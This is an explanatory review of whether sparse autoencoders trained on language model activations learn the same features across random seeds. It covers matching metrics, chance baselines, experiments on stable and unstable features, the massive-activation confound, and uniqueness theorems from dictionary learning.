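# Should sparse autoencoders be trained to agree across runs, or should their non-uniqueness be accepted?

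## Sparse autoencoders and how agreement between runs is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can interpret, called features. Training begins from random numbers, and two SAEs that begin from different random numbers often learn different features, even when their training is otherwise identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two large SAEs trained this way shared only 30% of their features. Some researchers see this as a defect to fix, while others accept it as a property of the method. How serious the disagreement appears depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

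### From activations to features

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model represents each token by a list of numbers called an activation vector, which has 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2. Each number is the output of one neuron. Interpreting the vector by looking for what makes each number large works badly, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron might become active on both legal citations and the names of fish.

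The usual explanation is that a model has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept gets a direction in the 768-dimensional space, spread over many neurons. These directions overlap a little, which does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a dictionary of $N$ vectors, where $N$ is large, and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. For example, in the main experiment of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used 16,384 vectors for GPT-2 and allowed 64 to be active on any one token.

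The rewriting takes two steps. First an encoder computes the code, a list $z$ of $N$ coefficients, from the activation vector $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most coefficients to zero and leaves none of them negative. Then a decoder adds up the active features:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,a_i$$

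The vector $a_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$. It is what people usually mean by "feature $i$", and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active on this input. Training adjusts all the learned numbers, often over a billion tokens, to make a loss as small as possible:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,R(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Papers mostly report it as explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of this error to the activations' total variance, so 1 means perfect reconstruction. The second term penalizes codes that aren't sparse. Without some pressure toward sparsity, a dictionary with twenty times more vectors than dimensions could reconstruct every activation exactly in countless ways, nearly all of them useless to someone trying to interpret the codes.

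The older way to encourage sparsity is the L1 penalty, where $R(z)$ is the sum of the coefficients and $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. This penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features it has correctly found. If an activation consists of exactly one feature, of length 1, at strength $s$, the loss as a function of its coefficient is $(s - z)^2 + \alpha z$, which is smallest at $z = s - \alpha/2$. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), TopK and some other newer designs were meant to remove this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest coefficients, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, train theirs on reconstruction error alone, apart from a small auxiliary term that revives features that have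 stopped firing (they no longer get a non-zero coefficient on anything). The drawback of TopK is that every token gets $k$ features, whether or not it needs that many.

### Which differences count

A run is one training of an SAE. In most of this literature, runs differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all fed their SAEs the same data in the same order, so their figures measure only sensitivity to the starting weights. Lim and colleagues note that a shared data order probably makes runs easier to match, but they did not test how varying the order as well would affect agreement.

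Differences in feature order and scale between runs are harmless because they don't change an SAE's reconstructions. The order of features is arbitrary, so feature 12 of one run may be feature 9,041 of another. In an SAE without TopK, doubling a feature's coefficient and halving the length of its decoder vector also leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Standard training removes this freedom in scale by fixing every decoder vector at length 1. The other differences between runs are in content, meaning that one dictionary contains a vector with no counterpart in the other.

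To find counterparts, one computes the cosine between every vector of the first dictionary and every vector of the second. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Then one has to pair them off, and here the order in which one picks can matter. Suppose $a_1$ has cosine 0.9 with $b_1$ and 0.8 with $b_2$, while $a_2$ has 0.85 with $b_1$ and 0.1 with $b_2$. Taking the best pair first gives 0.9 and then leaves $a_2$ with 0.1, a mean of 0.5. Swapping the partners gives 0.8 and 0.85, a mean of about 0.83. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from operations research, finds the pairing with the highest total without trying them all. The mean cosine under that pairing is the matched similarity:

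$$S(A,B) = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(a_i,\, b_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings of the two dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that urges the field to make consistency a priority, call it PW-MCC and take the absolute value of each cosine, so that two vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. That is a debatable choice for SAEs, whose coefficients cannot be negative, but in practice it seldom matters much. Other papers call nearly the same number stability or DCS.

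A method that needs less compute skips the one-to-one pairing and matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several features share the same neighbour. This can overstate agreement, but it hardly does in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the features matched under each method and found that the two sets overlapped at 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets.

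### Means, counts and probabilities

Matched similarity is an average over the whole dictionary. It is often more useful to count how many features have a real counterpart, which requires a cutoff. The cutoff is usually a cosine of 0.7, and a feature with a partner above it is called shared. Paulo and Belrose applied a stricter rule than most later work. They matched the SAEs twice, once by decoder vectors and once by encoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines reached 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues use only decoder vectors, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.

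The matched similarity of two runs doesn't determine how many features they share. Suppose one pair of four-feature dictionaries has matched cosines of 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, and another pair has four matched cosines of 0.8. Both pairs have a matched similarity of 0.80. With a cutoff between 0.6 and 0.8, the first pair shares two features and the second shares all four. With a cutoff of 0.85, the first pair still shares two, but the second shares none.

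So a score of 0.80 is hard to interpret on its own, and so is a percentage. The conventional cutoff of 0.7 is lenient, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between matched features. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, every type of SAE had fewer regularly matched features, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports the mean, the median and the share of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Once the features are matched, calculating these figures takes almost no extra computation.

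Measured agreement also depends on which features are counted. In one of Lim and colleagues' settings, with $k$ at 256, about 69% of the features never fired. Features with a match in both of the other runs made up 3.4% of the whole dictionary but about 16% of the live features.

Both numbers so far describe a pair of runs. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted one for each single feature, and defined its reappearance probability, the chance that another independent run contains a close match for it. They estimate it by training many SAEs, taking one as the anchor and counting. With $R$ other runs, and $b^{(r)}_j$ for feature $j$ of run $r$:

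$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{R}\;\#\Big\{\, r : \max_j \cos\big(a_i,\, b^{(r)}_j\big) \ge 0.7 \,\Big\}$$

They trained 96 SAEs, compared the anchor with the other 95, and called a feature stable if its estimate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. With that many runs, each estimate has a standard error of at most about 0.05. With three runs, the number Lim and colleagues used for most of their results, a feature can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. Three runs are enough to sort features roughly and take far less compute.

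### Agreement on codes

The measures above compare decoder vectors, but someone who uses an SAE mostly looks at its codes, meaning which features are active on a given sentence and how strongly. Two runs can agree on the vectors and differ in their codes, because the encoder determines when each feature fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes one way this can happen in a TopK SAE, which a comparison of decoder vectors cannot detect. A decoder vector is correct, but the matching encoder entry almost never produces a coefficient large enough to be among the top $k$, because other features have larger coefficients.

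*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement between dictionary vectors and agreement between coefficients separately. It pairs features from the two dictionaries by their vectors, then computes the correlation between each pair's coefficients over many inputs. The paper abbreviates the average correlation to MCC, but Song and colleagues use the same letters for the cosine score. On artificial data, where the true dictionary is known, an SAE with an L1 penalty and about 6,000 features recovered the true vectors with a matched similarity of 0.97, but its coefficients correlated with the true ones at only 0.78. When Choi and colleagues kept the same dictionary and computed the best coefficients for each input by direct optimization, the correlation rose to 0.96, which indicates that most of the error came from the encoder.

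On real activations, the two kinds of agreement can also occur together. Lim and colleagues took features with a match above 0.7 in both other runs and compared when the features and their matches fired. The median correlation was 0.90 with the best match and 0.03 or less with the second-best. This is reassuring about features that pass the cutoff, but the comparison excluded the rest, which in some of their settings make up most of the dictionary.

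### What chance alone would give

*PhysSAE* counts a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as low consistency. Two dictionaries of random vectors would also have a nonzero score, so 0.35 has to be compared with that score to tell whether it is better than chance.

Two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions are nearly at right angles. Their cosine scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for $d = 768$. Matching, however, does not look at a typical pair. It looks for the best of $N$ candidates, and the best of many draws lies well out in the tail. A standard bound, which Lifshits and Tadevosian (2021), in *Gaussian Assignment Process*, use in a study of random matchings, puts the expected maximum of $N$ normally distributed numbers at no more than $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations. So for the random baseline:

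$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 9.70}{768}} \approx 0.16 \qquad (N = 16{,}384,\; d = 768)$$

The bound is slightly too high at this size. With the correction terms that Lifshits and Tadevosian give for finite $N$, the factor falls from 4.4 standard deviations to about 4.0, and the baseline falls to 0.14. One-to-one matching cannot score higher than nearest-neighbour matching, because it can use each feature only once, but they prove that it scores almost as high in a large table of independent normal numbers. Two unrelated dictionaries of this size should therefore score roughly 0.15.

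The chance baseline depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu used the same kind of reasoning to calculate the baseline for nearest-neighbour matching, and the result was within 0.03% of what random dictionaries scored at widths from 128 to 1,024. In a small network with 128 dimensions, Liu's SAEs levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random score, which implies a baseline of 0.30. A score of 0.35 would be barely above chance in that network but more than double chance in GPT-2.

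Chance, by contrast, adds essentially nothing to counts of shared features, because a cosine of 0.7 in 768 dimensions is 19 standard deviations above the mean for random vectors. Lim and colleagues checked this by randomly rotating a trained dictionary, which preserves the angles between its vectors but destroys any correspondence with the other run, and found that no pair reached 0.7. Each measure therefore needs its own baseline, and *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* makes this a rule for every stability score. It reports cases where reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of the decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of random. Other ways of scoring SAEs need the same check. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) restricted either the vectors or the activation patterns to random values, and these SAEs still scored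 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

However, a score above the random baseline is weak evidence that SAEs agree. Liu found that resetting dead features during training briefly raised the agreement score to 0.888, before it fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. The spike was far above random, but it came from the resetting procedure rather than from anything the SAEs had learned.

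### Report, select or train

People who want more agreement between runs may want papers to report these scores, researchers to use them to choose settings such as $k$, or the training itself to make runs agree. Song and colleagues, who reached a matched similarity of 0.80 with TopK SAEs, argue for reporting the scores and also select by them, but they criticize one method of forcing SAEs into alignment for treating the effect and not the cause. Choi and colleagues redesign the training to get consistent results. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE's features as one useful way of dividing up the activations. If several ways are equally good, training for agreement could amount to choosing one of them by convention.

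## What differs between runs and what stays the same

The 30% figure comes from Llama 3 8B, the largest model Paulo and Belrose tested, where each SAE had about 131,000 features. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open model built for research, and 32,768-feature SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. An earlier write-up of the experiment by EleutherAI, where both authors work, gave 53% with the same cutoff, and the paper doesn't explain the change.

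The exact percentage is therefore less certain than the general pattern that features fall into two groups. Cosine similarity averaged 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings gave a feature the same partner and 0.33 when they gave it different partners. Paulo and Belrose call features without a good partner "orphans".

They then trained seven more SAEs to see whether the orphans had matches in the new runs. About 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that keeps falling towards zero. This suggests that some orphans would remain however many SAEs one trained, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

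Orphans can be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature from passages that activate it, then scored how well the explanation predicted which new passages would activate it. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan, whose explanation scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair because the explanation score was high in one run and low in the other, so the example doesn't show how common such features are.

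The overlap also depends on the settings. It fell as Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary wider or raised $k$, and rose with longer training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar trend with width, with two runs matching on 91.8% of features at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although $k$ was also twice as large at the greatest width. Earlier studies found that GPT-2 SAEs agreed on more than 90% of features, but Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used an L1 penalty.

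### Ninety-six runs of one SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's layer-7 residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Of the features, 52% were stable (matched in at least 95% of the other runs) and about 10% were unstable (matched in at most 5%). A histogram of the features' reappearance probabilities has a tall peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0.

The distribution has two peaks, but 38% of the features lie between the two cutoffs and belong to neither peak. The paper describes this middle group as relatively few features. The mean over all features is about 0.75, which implies that the middle group averages roughly 0.6.

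The mean is also the expected overlap between two runs, since it is the chance that a randomly chosen feature has a match in another run. This 75% overlap is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, possibly because the two studies used different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues used a dictionary half as wide and a looser matching rule that ignores the encoder.

They also compared types of SAE at the same layer and width, including BatchTopK, HierarchicalTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than $k$ features and others fewer. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets the feature's coefficient to zero when it is below that threshold.

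| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
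| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active features, the L1 penalty nearly eliminates unstable features, but explained variance drops from 0.892 to 0.833. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off looks less strict among SAEs with equal explained variance. At 0.902, JumpReLU has 3.8% unstable features and TopK has 11.8%, but JumpReLU uses 93 features per token and TopK uses 80.

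The unstable share varies at least as much between layers and models as between types of SAE. With TopK, it fell from 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma-2 2B, it was between 0.5% and 4.2%. The effect of width was also less uniform than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Making the dictionary four times wider cut the unstable share at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 8.8%, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

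Longer training makes features more consistent across runs, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features fell early, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable features was still rising slowly at the end, so the late gains came mostly from features of intermediate stability. Studies with short training will therefore find more disagreement than they would with longer training. Lim and colleagues compared three runs on a Pythia model. Among features that had a match in both other runs or in neither, the share with a match in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

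### What the unstable features do

In GPT-2, unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tend to respond to spelling. Among features whose explanations scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. For example, a typical unstable feature responded to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5, given only the explanations, sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

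Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters by masking features, which means setting their coefficients to zero. They masked either $N$ random stable features or $4N$ random unstable ones, because unstable features are less active. At the average firing rates, $4N$ unstable features fire about 1.6 times as often in total as $N$ stable ones, so the comparison, if anything, favors the unstable group. They measured the loss of explained variance, then put the masked reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

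On both measures, masking many unstable features did little damage, while masking far fewer stable features did much more. This is good evidence that the stable features account for most of what the SAE captures about the model's ordinary behaviour.

Lim and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. For each feature, they computed how much the reconstruction error grows when the feature is removed, counting only tokens where it fires so that rare features are not at a disadvantage. They then tested how well this number separates stable from unstable features, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The contribution to reconstruction scored 0.80 and firing frequency scored only 0.61, so the contribution is a much better guide to whether a feature will recur.

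### Different vectors in the same space

When a feature has no match in another run, that run may have failed to learn something, or it may have represented the same thing with different vectors. Suppose part of the activations lies in a plane, and one SAE covers the plane with three vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any point in the plane is a sum of at most two of them with non-negative coefficients. A second SAE does equally well with vectors at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every vector is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so the two SAEs share no features under the usual cutoff even though they cover the same plane.

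Gerasimov and colleagues looked for a higher-dimensional version of this in their GPT-2 dictionaries. They began by asking how many dimensions the unstable features occupy. They put the decoder vectors of the unstable features side by side in a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From these they calculated the effective rank:

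$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank of a set of vectors is exactly $r$ if they extend equally in $r$ directions and not at all in the others. It was about 498 for the unstable features (0.649 of the 768 dimensions) and about 621 for equally large samples of stable features (0.808). The unstable features therefore occupy a smaller space, though still a large one.

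The next step was to test whether this space is the same in every run. They took the $r$ main directions of the unstable features in run $a$ and calculated what share of the unstable vectors $X_s$ of another run $s$ lies in the space those directions span:

$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)\,X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}$$

Here $P_a(r)$ projects vectors onto the $r$ main directions of run $a$, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Run $a$'s main directions captured nearly as much of run $s$'s unstable vectors as run $s$'s own main directions did. So the unstable vectors occupy largely the same subspace across runs, even though the individual vectors don't recur.

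A classifier trained on one run to recognize unstable features from their decoder vectors alone also supports this, because it worked almost as well on another run. Its predictions were far from perfect, with an F1 score that levelled off at about 0.7. This score combines the share of unstable features the classifier finds with the share of features it labels unstable that really are.

Some overlap is expected by chance, as with matched similarity. In 768 dimensions, a random 500-dimensional subspace captures about 65% of the squared length of an average vector, so two large subspaces overlap substantially even if they are unrelated. The result is most informative at small $r$, where chance contributes little.

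Lim and colleagues argue against using this account to explain stable features as accidental matches. If many directions in a shared space were close together, a feature might pass the 0.7 cutoff by matching an unrelated neighbour. But they found that the firing patterns of matched features are most similar in crowded parts of the dictionary, and that features with close neighbours recur more often than isolated ones. This makes accidental matches an unlikely explanation for the stable features. It doesn't show whether the unstable features, which have no match, are different descriptions of the same space.

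### A test where the true features are known

Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2, so Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data to check whether a shared space can cause instability. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic vectors, and the other 20 lay in a single plane (a block of rank 2). Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features, each at strength 1. They then trained TopK SAEs with several different seeds on these activations.

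The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, and their learned vectors matched the true ones poorly. Even so, the space these vectors spanned was more similar between runs than chance would predict. Crowding features into a few dimensions is therefore enough to make the learned features unstable, even when the data contain definite true features.

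But a rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. The 0.7 cutoff accepts any vector within about 46 degrees on either side, which is a quarter of the circle. If another run had placed five vectors at random in the plane, a given direction would have a match with probability $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$. A reappearance probability of 0.25 suggests that most of the learned vectors also pointed partly out of the plane and mixed in some of the generic features. In a space of several hundred dimensions, however, a rotation alone could easily leave every vector without a match.

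Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared space as one mechanism that can produce instability and say that it need not account for every unstable feature in a real model. They also note that how many features count as stable or unstable, and which ones, depends on the cutoffs they chose.

### Can one ignore the features that don't recur?

If unstable features have little effect individually, whether runs agree matters less than the 30% figure suggests. Two researchers with different runs would mostly agree on the features that strongly affect the model's output, and much of their disagreement would concern features with weak effects. Someone who wanted consistent results could leave those out.

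The strongest evidence against this comes from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), where the features that seemed to matter most were less likely to recur than features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the language model predicts text when a single feature is removed from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

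The cause is a peculiarity of many language models. A few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous values in a few dimensions. These massive activations can put more than 90% of all the variance in the activations along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE could represent that direction with one feature, but it can also use several features that each point partly along it. Call the direction $v$, and let $u$ be any direction at right angles to it. Then for any angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees:

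$$a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-), \qquad d_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for any $u$ and $\theta$. TopK works equally well with every choice, so each run arrives at its own $u$ and $\theta$.

The same cancellation inflates the importance scores. With $\theta$ at 80 degrees, removing both features leaves a squared error of $a^2$, which is the whole signal. Removing only one leaves about $8.3\,a^2$, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's part at right angles to $v$. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in real models. In four of them, removing only the parts of the top features at right angles to $v$ reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

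These features rank as important partly because the test removes them by setting their coefficients to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced the coefficients with other non-zero values of the same feature, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred rose from 5.5% to 83%. In Pythia-1.4B it reached only 27.5%, so the choice of test is only part of the explanation.

The problem is also confined to a small part of the dictionary. Only about 1% of the live features (those that fire at all) help reconstruct the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan excluded features aligned with that direction from the ranking (0.7% to 3.9% of the live features, depending on the model), 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred. This may also explain why Gerasimov and colleagues did not see the problem. They removed random groups of features and averaged the results, and a few dozen exceptional features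 would barely affect that average.

With that correction, the claim that important features recur holds up well for the top-ranked features but is much weaker further down the ranking. Across all features, the rank correlation between importance and recurrence was only 0.11 to 0.19, so a moderately important feature may well be missing from the next run.

Weak average effects are also poor evidence about rare features. A feature that fires once in a million tokens can't noticeably change the average prediction loss, even if it is decisive on the tokens where it fires. Yet rare features may be the ones an investigator wants. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which trains SAEs on narrow subject areas to find rare concepts, lists detecting deception and recognizing underrepresented groups among the intended uses. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability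 for AI safety, rare and context-specific features vary most between runs.

The two large studies of stability cover few features this rare. The unstable features in GPT-2 fire on average about once in 550 tokens. Lim and colleagues excluded any feature that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about once in 13,000. Their finding that frequency predicts recurrence poorly may therefore not apply to rarer features.

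A researcher looking for one particular feature can use its reappearance probability $p$ to work out how many runs to train. The chance that at least one of $R$ runs contains the feature is $1 - (1-p)^R$. At $p = 0.75$, two runs give a chance of about 94%. At $p = 0.05$, it takes 14 runs to get better than even odds. The shared-space result makes missing the feature somewhat less serious, because a run without it may still represent the same information through a combination of other features. But the researcher would then have to find that combination, and SAEs are supposed to save researchers that kind of work.

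## When there is a single dictionary to agree on

Two runs can disagree because there is one best dictionary and at least one run failed to reach it, or because several dictionaries are equally good and each run ends at a different one. In the first case, better training would find the best dictionary. In the second, a method that makes runs agree chooses arbitrarily among the equally good dictionaries. The low overlaps that Paulo and Belrose measured are compatible with either cause.

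### Two dictionaries for one plane

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and fill the plane evenly in every direction. A dictionary has four vectors of length 1, pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and its coefficients cannot be negative. Every point lies on one of these directions or between two neighbouring ones, so at most two active features reconstruct it exactly. Turning all four vectors by 45 degrees gives a different dictionary that reconstructs every point equally well, also with at most two active features.

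More data or longer training can't favour either dictionary, because both already have zero error. An L1 penalty can't separate them either, because for points of length 1, the coefficients add up to 1.27 in both dictionaries when averaged over all directions. The sum is 1 for a point on a feature and 1.41 for a point halfway between two features.

Matched features in the two dictionaries are 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.707. This is just above the usual cutoff of 0.7, so the dictionaries count as sharing all four features, even though two such dictionaries can't be further apart. Two dictionaries can therefore share every feature by this measure and still differ enough that the choice between them matters.

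If the data instead lie only on the four original directions, one active feature per point is enough. With $k = 1$, a dictionary needs a vector along each direction to reach zero error, so the first dictionary is the only one of its size that does. The rotated dictionary with $k = 1$ loses half the squared length of every point.

This uniqueness depends on $k$. With $k = 2$, the rotated dictionary again reconstructs everything exactly, by adding two neighbours at strength 0.71 each. The two dictionaries then have the same reconstruction error, but the first has a lower L1 penalty because its coefficients add up to 1 rather than 1.41. Whether there is a single best dictionary depends on the data, the sparsity level and the loss together.

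### The spark condition and the uniqueness theorem

Researchers in signal processing studied this problem, which they call dictionary learning, before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Their results rely on a requirement called the spark condition. Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the features, and call a code $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its coefficients are non-zero. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if two different $k$-sparse codes never give the same reconstruction:

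$$A z = A z' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z, z'$$

If $Az = Az'$, then the difference $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $A$ maps it to zero. The condition is therefore equivalent to any $2k$ features being linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

Almost every dictionary passes this test if the space has at least $2k$ dimensions, as *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows. An SAE on GPT-2 with $k = 64$ needs 128 dimensions and has 768. Dictionaries then fail only through exact coincidences, such as two features that point in opposite directions or, for $k$ of 2 or more, three features in one plane. The artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues fails by design, because it has 20 features in a plane.

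Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the condition makes a dictionary unique if there are enough data. For $N$ features, they construct a set of

$$k\binom{N}{k}^2$$

There is a set of $k$-sparse codes $z$ with the following property for every dictionary $A$ that satisfies the spark condition. If another dictionary of $N$ vectors exactly reconstructs all the activations $Az$ with $k$-sparse codes of its own, then that dictionary equals $A$ and its codes equal the original codes, up to reordering and rescaling.

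A small case with three independent features in three dimensions and $k = 2$ shows why. Each activation combines two features, so the data lie on three planes, one for each pair. Any other dictionary of three vectors with zero error must cover the same planes with pairs of its own vectors. The plane of features 1 and 2 crosses the plane of features 1 and 3 along the line of feature 1. With only three vectors available, the two pairs that cover these planes must share one, and that vector must lie on this line. The same reasoning fixes the other two features.

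For larger $k$, the data lie on many $k$-dimensional subspaces, and the features are again the lines where these subspaces cross. The example of the evenly filled plane has only one plane, so there are no crossings to determine the features.

The theorem allows negative coefficients, which ordinary SAEs don't. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that trained SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite features, which makes it unclear whether the theory applies to them. The four-vector dictionary above contains two exactly opposite pairs, so it fails the spark condition even at $k = 1$. But when coefficients cannot be negative, data on the four directions still determine it completely. An SAE's dictionary can therefore be unique even if it fails the condition.

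### From the theorem to TopK

Song and colleagues use an adapted version of the theorem to explain why TopK SAEs can agree. Their version requires both dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition, while Hillar and Sommer require it of only one. To show that trained dictionaries do satisfy it, they rely on what they call the round-trip property. If one decodes any $k$-sparse code and encodes the result, the same code comes back:

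$$E(Az) = z \qquad \text{for every } k\text{-sparse } z$$

Suppose an SAE has the round-trip property but its dictionary fails the spark condition. Then some sum of at most $2k$ features, with nonzero weights, equals zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different $k$-sparse codes, $z$ and $z'$, with the same reconstruction $x$. The round-trip property requires the encoder to map $x$ to both $z$ and $z'$, which is impossible because the encoder produces a single output for $x$. The dictionary must therefore satisfy the spark condition.

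The proof is sound, but it needs strong assumptions. Song and colleagues derive the round-trip property by assuming zero reconstruction error and training data that produce every possible $k$-sparse code. There are infinitely many such codes, so no finite dataset produces them all. Song and colleagues accept this and treat diverse data as an approximation.

The usual encoder is a second obstacle, because it only multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias before selecting the top $k$. To return every $k$-sparse code unchanged, with $k$ of at least 2, each row of the encoder matrix would need a dot product of 1 with its own feature and 0 with every other feature. That would make all $N$ features linearly independent, but a $d$-dimensional space can contain at most $d$ linearly independent vectors. No standard SAE with more features than dimensions can therefore have the property exactly.

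Its dictionary can still satisfy the spark condition, as almost all dictionaries do. But the round-trip argument doesn't explain the agreement that TopK SAEs reach in practice.

### How much data is enough

Song and colleagues tested the theory on a toy case with 8 dimensions, 16 true features, $k = 3$ and 50,000 samples. There are 560 ways to choose 3 features out of 16, so the theorem requires $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ samples, about 19 times as many as they used. Their TopK SAEs nevertheless scored 0.97 on matching the true features, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty.

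The two numbers don't conflict, because the theorem gives an amount of data that is sufficient but may not be necessary. Its proof has to rule out every rival dictionary, however it distributes the samples among its own sets of features, so it uses 1,680 samples for each of the 560 sets. Hillar and Sommer also show that if the coefficients are random, $k + 1$ samples per set are enough with probability one. In the toy case that is 2,240 samples in total, and 50,000 random samples average about 89 per set.

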